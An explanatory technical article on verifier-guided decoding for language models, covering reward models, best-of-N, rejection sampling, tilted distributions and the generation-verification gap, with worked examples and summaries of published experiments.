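# Verifier-guided decoding and the power of separate reward models to reject language model outputs

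## What are a generator and a verifier, and how does one judge the other?

Verifier-guided decoding is a family of methods for improving a language model's outputs without retraining it. The language model, called the generator, writes several candidate outputs. A second program, the verifier, evaluates them, and a fixed rule uses the evaluations to choose which candidate the user receives. The verifier can be another neural network, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, or nearly anything else that can tell better outputs from worse ones. Developers use these methods mostly for mathematics and programming, where wrong answers are common and checks are often available. Safety filters have the same structure, but the second program checks for harm rather than mistakes.

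### How one prompt yields many candidates

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ is therefore a product:

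$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The sequence of tokens a generator produces in one run is called a trajectory. It includes any reasoning the model writes before its answer and any actions it takes with tools. An unfinished trajectory is called a prefix. Each token depends on the ones before it, so sampling a different token early in a solution can change all the rest, which is why the same prompt yields different candidates.

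A setting called temperature controls how much the candidates differ. If $z_v$ is the model's raw score for token $v$, the program draws $v$ with probability proportional to $\exp(z_v/T)$. As the temperature $T$ falls towards zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1, and repeated runs give practically the same text. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set the temperature to 0 when their model generated one solution to a school arithmetic problem and to 0.7 when it generated a hundred, because these values worked best in their tests.

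Drawing more outputs helps more on some problems than on others. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark of competition questions 27% of the time on average, but almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested. On those 44, even a perfect verifier would have almost no correct answers to select.

### How a reward model learns to score

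A reward model is a learned verifier that returns a number. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the final layer, which produces a probability for each token, with a small layer that produces a single score $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$. The score's meaning depends on the training data, which has two common sources.

One is human preference. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first response wins:

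$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a score 2 points higher gives about 0.88. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all annotated pairs.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The model therefore learns from the comparisons which responses are better than others, but not whether any of them is good enough. That is sufficient for picking the best candidate, but a system that must be able to reject every candidate also needs a cut-off, which the comparisons don't provide.

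The other source is correctness labels, which are easy to produce when a program can compare a final answer with a known one. Cobbe and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, first fine-tuned a generator on about 7,500 training problems. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem, labelled every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct. Because the labels ignore the reasoning, a solution whose two mistakes cancel out counts as correct, and the verifier learns from it.

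Correctness labels can also be used to build comparisons for training a verifier. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) took 32,000 mathematics problems, collected one response to each from ten language models, and graded the responses automatically. They discarded every problem on which all ten responses were right or all ten were wrong, since these offered no contrast to learn from. They trained the verifier on 11,420 groups of responses, applying the Bradley–Terry loss to every pairing of a correct response with an incorrect one, plus a small penalty that keeps the scores centred near zero. They then used this 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to judge a generator with 32 billion parameters.

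### Kinds of verifier

A reward model of this type reads a candidate once and emits a number. A judging language model writes a critique before giving its verdict, which takes far more computation. Montgomery and colleagues measured the difference on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Scoring 32 candidate solutions with their small reward model took about 2% of the computation used to write them. Checking the same 32 once with Heimdall, a judging model that reasons at length, required over 50% more computation than writing them. With a large enough computation budget, Heimdall still overtook the small reward model, even when they combined the reward model's scores with a vote among the candidates' answers.

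Other verifiers are programs that need no training. Unit tests run a candidate program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean follows by the rules. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, class proof checkers as oracles, because a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct, and class unit tests and judging models as imperfect. The guarantee covers only the formal statement. The original question must first be translated into that statement, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, still count as a significant challenge. Hand-written rules are the crudest option. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification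 Design for Test-time Scaling*, give the example of a rule that fails to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes".

When the generator acts on a computer, the state in which it leaves the computer may be more informative than the text of its trajectory. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a verifier that opens the files and websites an agent has worked on. During repeated checks, the verifier is only allowed to read, so that one check does not change what the next one finds.

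Verifiers also differ in how much of a trajectory they score. An outcome reward model scores only complete trajectories, while a process reward model scores the steps of an unfinished one. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues fits neither definition exactly, because it made a prediction after every token but its labels came only from final answers. It trained more slowly than a version that scored each solution once, at the end, but eventually outperformed it.

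A score $f(y)$ becomes a yes/no decision once someone fixes a threshold $c$ and accepts $y$ whenever $f(y) \ge c$. Best-of-N uses only the scores and returns the highest-scoring of N complete candidates, even if all of them are bad. Rejection sampling uses the decision, drawing candidates one at a time and returning the first that passes. Stroebl and colleagues reserve the word "verification" for accepting or rejecting each candidate on its own and call choosing the highest-scoring one "ranking", though they acknowledge that the literature often blurs the two.

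### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier that gives yes/no decisions can make two mistakes. It can pass a bad output (a false acceptance) or block a good one (a false rejection). *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives everyday examples of both. Unit tests miss edge cases and accept faulty programs, while checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid ways to write an answer, so they can reject correct answers. Learned judges also make mistakes, and their errors overlap. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judging models.

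Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are correct, and a verifier sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 240 | 60 (false rejections) | 300 |
| Wrong candidates | 70 (false acceptances) | 630 | 700 |

The verifier accepts 240 of 300 correct candidates (80%) and 70 of 700 wrong ones (10%). Of the 310 candidates it accepts, 70 are wrong, or 23%. This share is higher than 10% because the generator produced so many wrong candidates.

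With a higher threshold, the verifier might accept only 7 of the wrong candidates (1%), but also only 120 of the correct ones (40%). At the lowest threshold, it accepts everything. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the acceptance rate for correct outputs against the acceptance rate for wrong ones over all thresholds. A useless verifier's curve follows the diagonal, while a good verifier's curve rises steeply from the origin because it accepts many correct outputs before it starts to accept wrong ones. A fixed test suite that only reports pass or fail has no threshold to adjust, so it gives a single point between the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1).

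Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) explains this area as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If researchers pool candidates from many tasks, a verifier can get a larger area by scoring answers to easy tasks higher, which doesn't help it choose among candidates for the same task. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, Iyengar measured an area of 0.79 with the tasks pooled and 0.75 within tasks. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by defining the curve for one query and one generator at a time.

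Filling in such a table also requires knowing which candidates are correct, so researchers need a stronger check than the verifier under study. Stroebl and colleagues used the original unit tests of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, as their verifier, and the much larger test suite of HumanEval+ to determine which programs were correct. They point out that any bug missed by both suites makes their count of false acceptances too low. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares verifiers ranging from one that accepts everything, through artificial ones built to reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs, to the full set of public and private tests. Because that full set also defines which programs count as correct, it makes no errors by definition.

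### A warning about "false positive"

Most papers in this field call one of these two errors a "false positive", but they disagree on which. Stroebl and colleagues use the term for one kind of false acceptance, a wrong program that passes the tests. Wang and colleagues use it for another, a solution with the right final answer but flawed reasoning, which a checker that looks only at answers accepts.

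Writers on safety use "false positive" for the opposite error, a false rejection. *Parallax*, a 2026 paper on securing AI agents, tested its filters on 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files and sending email. In the strictest configuration the filters blocked 18, which the paper reports as a 36% false positive rate. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier that had learned to spot malicious instructions in text and wrongly flagged ordinary agent commands. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "false positive" for a harmless exchange that a safety classifier flags.

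The reversal occurs because a "positive" is whatever the detector is looking for, which is correctness in one literature and harm in the other. This can mislead badly. A low false positive rate for a proof-of-correctness check means that little bad output gets through. For a safety filter, it means that the filter seldom flags harmless output, but the rate doesn't measure how much harmful output gets past.

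### From reranking to the present question

Picking the best of several machine outputs, known as best-of-N, is older than large language models. Montgomery and colleagues trace it to Charniak and Johnson, who reranked a sentence parser's candidate analyses in 2005. Cobbe and colleagues applied trained verifiers to school mathematics in 2021. With 100 candidates per problem, their 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400 and then fell. They attributed the drop to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

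Their system always returned the top-ranked of the hundred solutions, even when all hundred were wrong. Adding a yes/no verdict does not by itself allow a system to refuse. In the experiments of *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), the generator tries up to ten times to produce a solution the verifier accepts, and if the verifier rejects all ten, the procedure keeps the tenth anyway. Iyengar analyses a stricter rule, under which the system returns no answer when the verifier accepts nothing. The same verifier, with the same ROC curve, can be used under either rule, but only under Iyengar's is its rejection a veto, meaning a decision that by itself prevents an output from being released or continued.

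## How do best-of-N and rejection sampling change what a model outputs?

Best-of-N and rejection sampling change the distribution of answers to a prompt without changing the generator's weights. For both methods, a short formula gives the new distribution exactly.

Suppose a generator can write only three outputs for some prompt. It writes A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.1, and the verifier scores them 1, 2 and 3. Without any selection by the verifier, the average score is 1.4. Real generators have far more possible outputs, but the arithmetic is the same.

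### Best-of-N

1. Draw N complete outputs independently from the generator, all for the same prompt.
2. Score each of them with the verifier.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the output distribution from one observation: the winner scores no higher than some value exactly when all N candidates do. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw scores at most as high as output $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs share a score, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

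$$p_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

With N = 4, the method returns A only if all four draws are A, which happens with probability $0.7^4 = 0.240$. All four draws are A or B with probability $0.9^4 = 0.656$, so it returns B with probability 0.656 − 0.240 = 0.416. It returns C with the remaining probability of 0.344. The average score rises from 1.4 to 2.10.

The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so best-of-4 would return C exactly as often if the verifier scored it 300 instead of 3. Whatever the scores, best-of-N can raise an output's probability to at most N times its original value, because the output has to appear among the N draws to be chosen. In the example, C's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.344, within its limit of 0.4.

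### Rejection sampling

1. Fix a threshold $c$ and, if desired, a maximum number of draws $K$.
2. Draw one output and score it.
3. If the score is at least $c$, return the output and stop. Otherwise discard it and repeat step 2.
4. After $K$ failures, stop and return nothing.

Beirami and colleagues analyse the version without a cap, under the name "rewind-and-repeat". Let $w$ be the probability that a single draw passes. The method then returns $y$ with probability

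$$p_c(y) = \begin{cases} p(y)/w & \text{if } r(y) \ge c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and needs $1/w$ draws on average. Every output below the threshold disappears, and the others all grow by the same factor. With a threshold of 2, for example, B and C both pass, and B remains twice as common as C even though the verifier prefers C.

With a threshold of 3, only C passes. Without a cap on draws, rejection sampling always returns C, after ten draws on average. With a cap of four draws, it returns C 34.4% of the time, the same as best-of-4, because both methods return C exactly when it appears among the four draws. In the other 65.6% of cases, rejection sampling returns nothing, while best-of-4 returns an A or a B.

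The cap changes how often the user gets an accepted output, but not the proportions among accepted outputs. Lowering the threshold to 2 while keeping the cap of four would reduce failures to 24%. But C would appear only 25% of the time, less often than under best-of-4, because the procedure stops at the first B even if the next draw would have been a C.

### How far the distribution moves

The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the generator's:

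$$D(p_N \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p_N(y)\,\ln\frac{p_N(y)}{p(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. Developers want it small because a distribution close to the generator's probably keeps the abilities that the verifier doesn't score. For best-of-N, whatever the prompt and whatever the verifier,

$$D(p_N \,\|\, p) \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The bound is 0.64 for four candidates, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. In the example, the true value for four candidates is 0.47. The exponential of 0.47 is 1.6, so best-of-4 makes the outputs it returns about 1.6 times as likely as before, on a geometric average.

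To see where the bound comes from, rank all outputs by score and give each draw a percentile $u$ in that ranking, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of N such percentiles has density $N u^{N-1}$, and its divergence from the even spread is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

A common output covers a range of percentiles (A covers 0 to 0.7). Selection pushes draws towards the top of that range, but they all still produce A. Part of the shift in percentiles therefore doesn't change the outputs, which is why the expression is an upper bound. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the bound in essentially this way, using exponential random variables instead of percentiles. The proof covers infinite sets of outputs and, under a mild condition, verifiers that give different outputs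 the same score. The bound becomes an equality when each output has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

Many papers had used the expression as if it were the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues refute this with an example of two equally likely outputs, one scoring higher than the other, where the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ but the expression grows without limit as N increases. When they asked Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, for the capital of France, the expression was well off at around 20 candidates, because a few phrasings carry most of the probability. It is accurate for long, varied outputs that are each improbable, as long as N is not too large. Because the expression overstates the divergence when it is wrong, published comparisons that used it have, if anything, made best-of-N look worse than it is.

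The divergence $D$ also limits how much the verifier's score can rise. Mroueh shows that if the scores of the generator's outputs have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the average score can rise by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D}$. For best-of-N, $D$ grows no faster than $\ln N$, so the returns diminish quickly. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 takes a hundred times as much computation but raises this bound by about half. True quality can level off sooner than the verifier's score, or even fall.

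For uncapped rejection sampling, the divergence from the generator is exactly $\ln(1/w)$. In the example, a threshold of 2 gives a divergence of 1.20 and an average score of 2.33. Best-of-6 reaches a slightly higher average score, 2.35, with a divergence of only 0.81, because it still occasionally returns A, which rejection sampling eliminates. But it takes six draws, while rejection sampling needs 3.3 on average. Beirami and colleagues conclude that, in general, best-of-N gives more improvement for a given divergence, while rejection sampling gives more for a given amount of computation.

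### The tilted distribution

Best-of-N does not make the best possible trade between score and divergence. To find the distribution that does, put a price $\beta > 0$ on each unit of divergence and look for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(q\,\|\,p).$$

The unique solution is the exponentially tilted distribution,

$$p^*_\beta(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

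This distribution multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. When $\beta$ is very large, the factors are nearly equal and the result is close to the generator's own distribution. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring output. With $\beta = 1$, the weights of A, B and C are $0.7e$, $0.2e^2$ and $0.1e^3$, or 1.90, 1.48 and 2.01. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373. The objective is 1.68 for this distribution, compared with 1.63 for best-of-4 and 1.40 for the generator alone.

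This objective originated outside decoding, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the same formula as the standard goal for training language models on human preferences, where an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to approach it. Sampling from the tilted distribution at decoding time would in principle reach the same target without any training. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) explains that the aim is often to favour high scores while keeping some diversity or staying near the original model, which is a reason to want a distribution instead of the single top output.

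No practical program can sample from it directly. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that choosing even the next token correctly would require summing over every possible continuation of the text, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length. A program can instead draw complete outputs, score them and choose among them.

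### Samplers that approximate the tilt

Ordinary best-of-N already approximates the tilted distribution fairly well in win rate, meaning how often its output beats a fresh draw from the generator. In a three-output example, Beirami and colleagues found that the two could have quite different probabilities but nearly equal win rates at the same divergence. The probabilities also differ in the example here, where best-of-4 returns B more often than C and the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1$ does the reverse. Best-of-N also has only one control, the whole number N, so score and divergence change together in steps.

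*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second control. The method draws N candidates as before, then picks candidate $i$ at random with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r(y_j)/\beta}}.$$

Soft best-of-N becomes ordinary best-of-N when $\beta$ is very small and a single draw from the generator when $\beta$ is very large. For any fixed $\beta$, the divergence between the output distribution and the tilted one shrinks in proportion to 1/N, a rate that the paper proves cannot be improved in general. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a hundred candidates guarantee a divergence below 0.01 as long as $\beta$ is at least 0.62. Smaller values of $\beta$ tilt the distribution more sharply and need more candidates. In the running example, where the scores are more widely spaced, four candidates approximate the target poorly. Soft best-of-4 with $\beta = 1$ returns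 C 23% of the time against a target of 37%, mostly because C is missing from two batches in three.

A newer variant closes the gap faster and is a form of rejection sampling. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) adds a random bonus, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, to each candidate's $r(y)/\beta$ and returns the candidate with the highest total. A candidate's total reaches the threshold $r_{\max}/\beta$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score any output can get, with probability $e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, C always reaches the threshold, B reaches it 37% of the time and A 14% of the time. Outputs that reach it follow the tilted distribution exactly, so the program can check the candidates in random order, return the first whose total reaches the threshold, and return the one with the highest total if none does.

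In the example, the chance that at least one of four draws is accepted is 71%. The chance that none is accepted falls geometrically with more draws, from 29% with four to 0.2% with twenty. With four draws, the output is C 27% of the time, which is below the 37% target but closer than soft best-of-4 gets. Stopping once a candidate is accepted also saves computation. In experiments on mathematics and science questions, a small model proposed candidates for each reasoning step and a larger model helped to score them. The program scored the candidates in two batches and skipped the second if the first contained an accepted candidate. Compared with a similar system using soft best-of-N, this cut the estimated computation by 14% with two candidates and by 39% with sixteen, at about the same accuracy. Faster convergence helps only if the target distribution is worth reaching, and Liu, Wan and Gündüz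 note that it may not be when the verifier is flawed.

Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues propose, keeps ordinary best-of-N but makes the number of candidates random: one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$. Why this should help is easiest to see when the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-N then gives a score $u$ the density $Nu^{N-1}$, a power of $u$, while the tilted density is an exponential. Averaging the powers over a Poisson number of candidates produces

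$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)},$$

which is an exponential apart from a slowly growing factor. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, for the same average score, its divergence from the generator exceeds the tilted distribution's by at most 0.007. That figure relies on evenly spread scores. With only three scores, as in the example, and $\mu = 3$, the excess is about 0.03, against 0.05 for best-of-4. What the method does offer in any case is a single control that moves continuously.

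The table collects the results for the example. Rounding accounts for any row that does not sum to 1.

| Method | A | B | C | Nothing | Average draws | Divergence from generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.240 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 0 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Rejection, threshold 3, at most 4 draws | 0 | 0 | 0.344 | 0.656 | 3.4 | not defined |
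| Rejection, threshold 3, no cap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Rejection, threshold 2, no cap | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 0 | cannot be sampled directly | 0.34 |
| Soft best-of-4, β = 1 | 0.484 | 0.282 | 0.233 | 0 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3 | 0.285 | 0.382 | 0.333 | 0 | 4 | 0.39 |

### What selection cannot do

None of these methods can return a fourth output, D, that the generator never writes, however highly the verifier would have scored it. The tilted distribution also excludes D, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves zero. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the generator gives some probability to the best responses. A language model sampled at an ordinary temperature gives almost every text some tiny probability,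 but in practice an output with a probability of one in a billion is as unreachable as D, because best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a million attempts. Iyengar's 44 competition problems, which a small model almost never solved, are an example.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a related limit for imperfect reward models. They divide the probability that an ideal policy gives each of its responses by the probability that the generator gives it, then average these ratios. For the policy "always return C", the average is 10. The larger the average, the more a given error in the reward model can reduce quality in the worst case, and extra sampling cannot remove that loss.

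Best-of-N also returns an output even when every candidate is bad. If only C is acceptable to the user, best-of-4 returns an unacceptable output 65.6% of the time, without flagging it. Subtracting 100 from every score would not change its choices. It also would not change the tilted distribution or the samplers that approximate it, because the constant cancels. Rejection sampling is the only method here that depends on the level of the scores as well as the differences between them, so it is the only one that needs more than a reward model trained purely on comparisons.

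Rejection sampling needs more computation when fewer outputs pass its threshold. If each output passes with probability $w$, the sampler needs $1/w$ draws on average, which is ten when one output in ten passes and a thousand when one in a thousand does. Some runs take much longer than average. A 95% chance of at least one acceptance requires 29 draws in the first case and 2,995 in the second. If nothing passes, an uncapped sampler never stops. The developer seldom knows $w$ in advance, since it changes from prompt to prompt and is likely to be small on hard prompts. Best-of-N draws the same number of candidates for every prompt, so output quality is lower on hard prompts. If one output in a thousand is acceptable, a batch of a hundred contains an acceptable output less than 10% of the time.

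## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Best-of-N and rejection sampling can only return outputs that the generator writes, so they help only if the verifier can tell the good outputs from the bad ones. Developers hope that this is easier than writing a good output, and they call the difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap. The phrase has at least three meanings. It can mean the extra computation needed to find a solution rather than check one, the improvement a generator gets when a verifier filters its samples, or the difference between coverage (the probability that at least one candidate is correct) and the accuracy of the selected candidate. A better verifier increases the second quantity but reduces the third, so whether a large gap is desirable depends on which definition a paper uses.

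### Finding a route and checking one

A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once. To check a proposed route through 20 points, a program confirms that each point appears once and looks up about 20 connections. Finding a route is much harder, because 20 points allow about $6 \times 10^{16}$ closed routes. Good algorithms avoid trying them all, but the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with the number of points. A fast algorithm would exist if P = NP, which means that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody has disproved it.

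How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce it depends on the exact question. A program can easily confirm that a delivery route is shorter than 100 kilometres, but not that it is the shortest possible. Similarly, nobody knows a quick way to check the claim that a network has no Hamiltonian cycle.

A language model can learn to check Hamiltonian cycles without learning to find them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained reward models from Pythia-1B, a small open language model. Each prompt described a network with at least one Hamiltonian cycle, and the training data paired an ordering of its points that formed a cycle with one that did not. One version had the usual scoring layer. The other, called an implicit reward model, computed its score from the probabilities the language model gives to text:

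$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\pi$ is the model after it and $\beta$ is a constant. Raising an output's score in this version means making the model more likely to write it, so one might expect the model to need to learn to write cycles. It did not. On test networks, the implicit version scored the true cycle higher in 99.3% of pairs and the version with a scoring layer did so in 98.0%, averaged over three training runs. When Razin and colleagues asked the implicit version to generate cycles, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

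An implicit reward model can learn to verify answers it almost never produces, because its score depends on the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ even if training multiplies the probability of writing a correct answer by no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the constant that scales the score. If $\delta = \beta$, that factor is about 2.7. A model that originally wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts could become a perfect verifier while still writing one less than three times in a trillion.

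The experiment tested the model on pairs of one right and one wrong ordering. It does not show that the model could find a cycle by filtering random orderings, because even with a 1% error rate, far more wrong orderings would pass than there are right ones.

### The improvement from filtering

Few questions that people ask language models come with a check as clean as this one, so researchers also measure the gap by experiment. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$ as

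$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f),$$

where $J$ is average quality and $f_g$ is the generator's output distribution after reweighting by the verifier's scores. With a yes/no verifier, reweighting means keeping only the accepted outputs, as uncapped rejection sampling does. In the invented example of 1,000 candidates used earlier, 300 were correct, and the verifier accepted 310, of which 240 were correct. Filtering therefore raises accuracy from 30% to 77%, a gap of 47 percentage points.

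For a single prompt, if $w$ is the weight an output receives and $u$ is its true quality, the definition works out to

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

The gap is positive whenever the verifier's weights correlate positively with quality, even weakly. It is zero if all the outputs have the same quality, because filtering then can't select better ones.

A generator that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest improvement possible. In the example, that is 47 points out of a possible 70, or 0.68.

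They measured both quantities for Qwen, Llama and Yi models that judged their own work and had no training beyond pretraining. Each model wrote 128 responses to every question in two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH, then scored each response once. For very small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of asking for a judgement, although these models did solve some of the problems. Llama-3 8B also had no positive gap under some of the tests that used its probability of answering "Correct", but medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a score. With some prompts that asked for this reasoning, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining.

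When one model judged another, the gap between generation and verification grew with the verifier's ability and shrank with the generator's. A stronger generator leaves less room for improvement, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the models' own filtered outputs, the gap fell to about zero within a handful of rounds and the outputs became less varied.

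### The distance between coverage and selection

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the same name for what the verifier fails to recover. They subtract the accuracy of the selected answers from coverage, so a perfect verifier has a gap of zero. The total room for improvement from drawing N candidates splits into two parts:

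$$\text{coverage} - \text{single-attempt accuracy} = \underbrace{(\text{selected} - \text{single})}_{\text{recovered}} + \underbrace{(\text{coverage} - \text{selected})}_{\text{missed}}.$$

Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, is often much higher than single-attempt accuracy. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) applied repeated sampling to SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts. If every issue had the same 15.9% chance per attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so the chance must have been close to zero on many issues. Across several tasks, coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew 10,000-fold. But where no automatic check was available, selecting answers by majority vote or with a reward model stopped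 improving after several hundred samples.

Majority voting levels off with more samples, even when they include the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten samples have a 97% chance of including the right answer, and more samples bring that chance closer to 100%. But more samples also bring the vote shares closer to 30% and 40%, so the wrong answer wins more reliably. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting accuracy converges to a limit that depends only on the model's output distribution.

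Weighting the votes by a reward model's scores changes the limit on majority voting but does not remove it. For example, if the right answer gets 30% of the votes and a wrong answer gets 40%, average scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give weighted shares of 0.24 and 0.20, and the right answer wins. With average scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the weighted shares are 0.18 and 0.20, and the wrong answer wins however many samples the model draws. Accuracy also levels off when choosing the highest-scoring candidate because, as Cobbe and colleagues explained, a larger pool contains more wrong answers that score highly.

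### How much later verifiers recover

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, a system that combines many imperfect verifiers. They collected 33 reward models and judging models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used them to select among answers from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. With correctness labels for all the answers, the researchers could weight the verifiers so that the ensemble scored up to 11.2 points higher than a plain average. With labels for only 1% of the data, this approach's accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

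Weaver avoids most of the labelling by estimating each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. It first turns all scores into yes/no votes and drops the verifiers that look uninformative. Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that are correct, and let verifier $i$ accept correct candidates at rate $a_i$ and wrong ones at rate $b_i$. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, then

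$$P(\text{both accept}) = \pi\, a_i a_j + (1-\pi)\, b_i b_j.$$

If 30% of candidates are correct, two verifiers that each accept 80% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones will both accept a candidate 19.9% of the time. If each instead accepted the same total share (31%) at random, both would accept only 9.6% of the time, so the extra agreement is a sign of accuracy. Weaver estimates the acceptance rates that best explain the agreement between every pair of verifiers, then combines their votes using Bayes' rule. It needs labels only to estimate $\pi$, the share of candidates that are correct, and five to ten labelled questions can be enough.

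Weaver's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make errors independently. If two verifiers make the same mistakes, Weaver counts their agreement as evidence that both are accurate. Iyengar's eight judging models often accepted the same wrong answers, so they would violate this assumption.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver still reached an average accuracy of 87.7% across several reasoning and mathematics tasks, close to that of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The improvement was 14.5% over a single answer for 70-billion-parameter models, 13.5% over majority voting, and 17.1% over a plain average of the verifiers. The plain average therefore did worse than majority voting, which ignores the verifiers. They also trained a single 400-million-parameter model to imitate the ensemble's scores, and it kept 98.7% of the accuracy while cutting the computation for verification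 by up to 99.97%.

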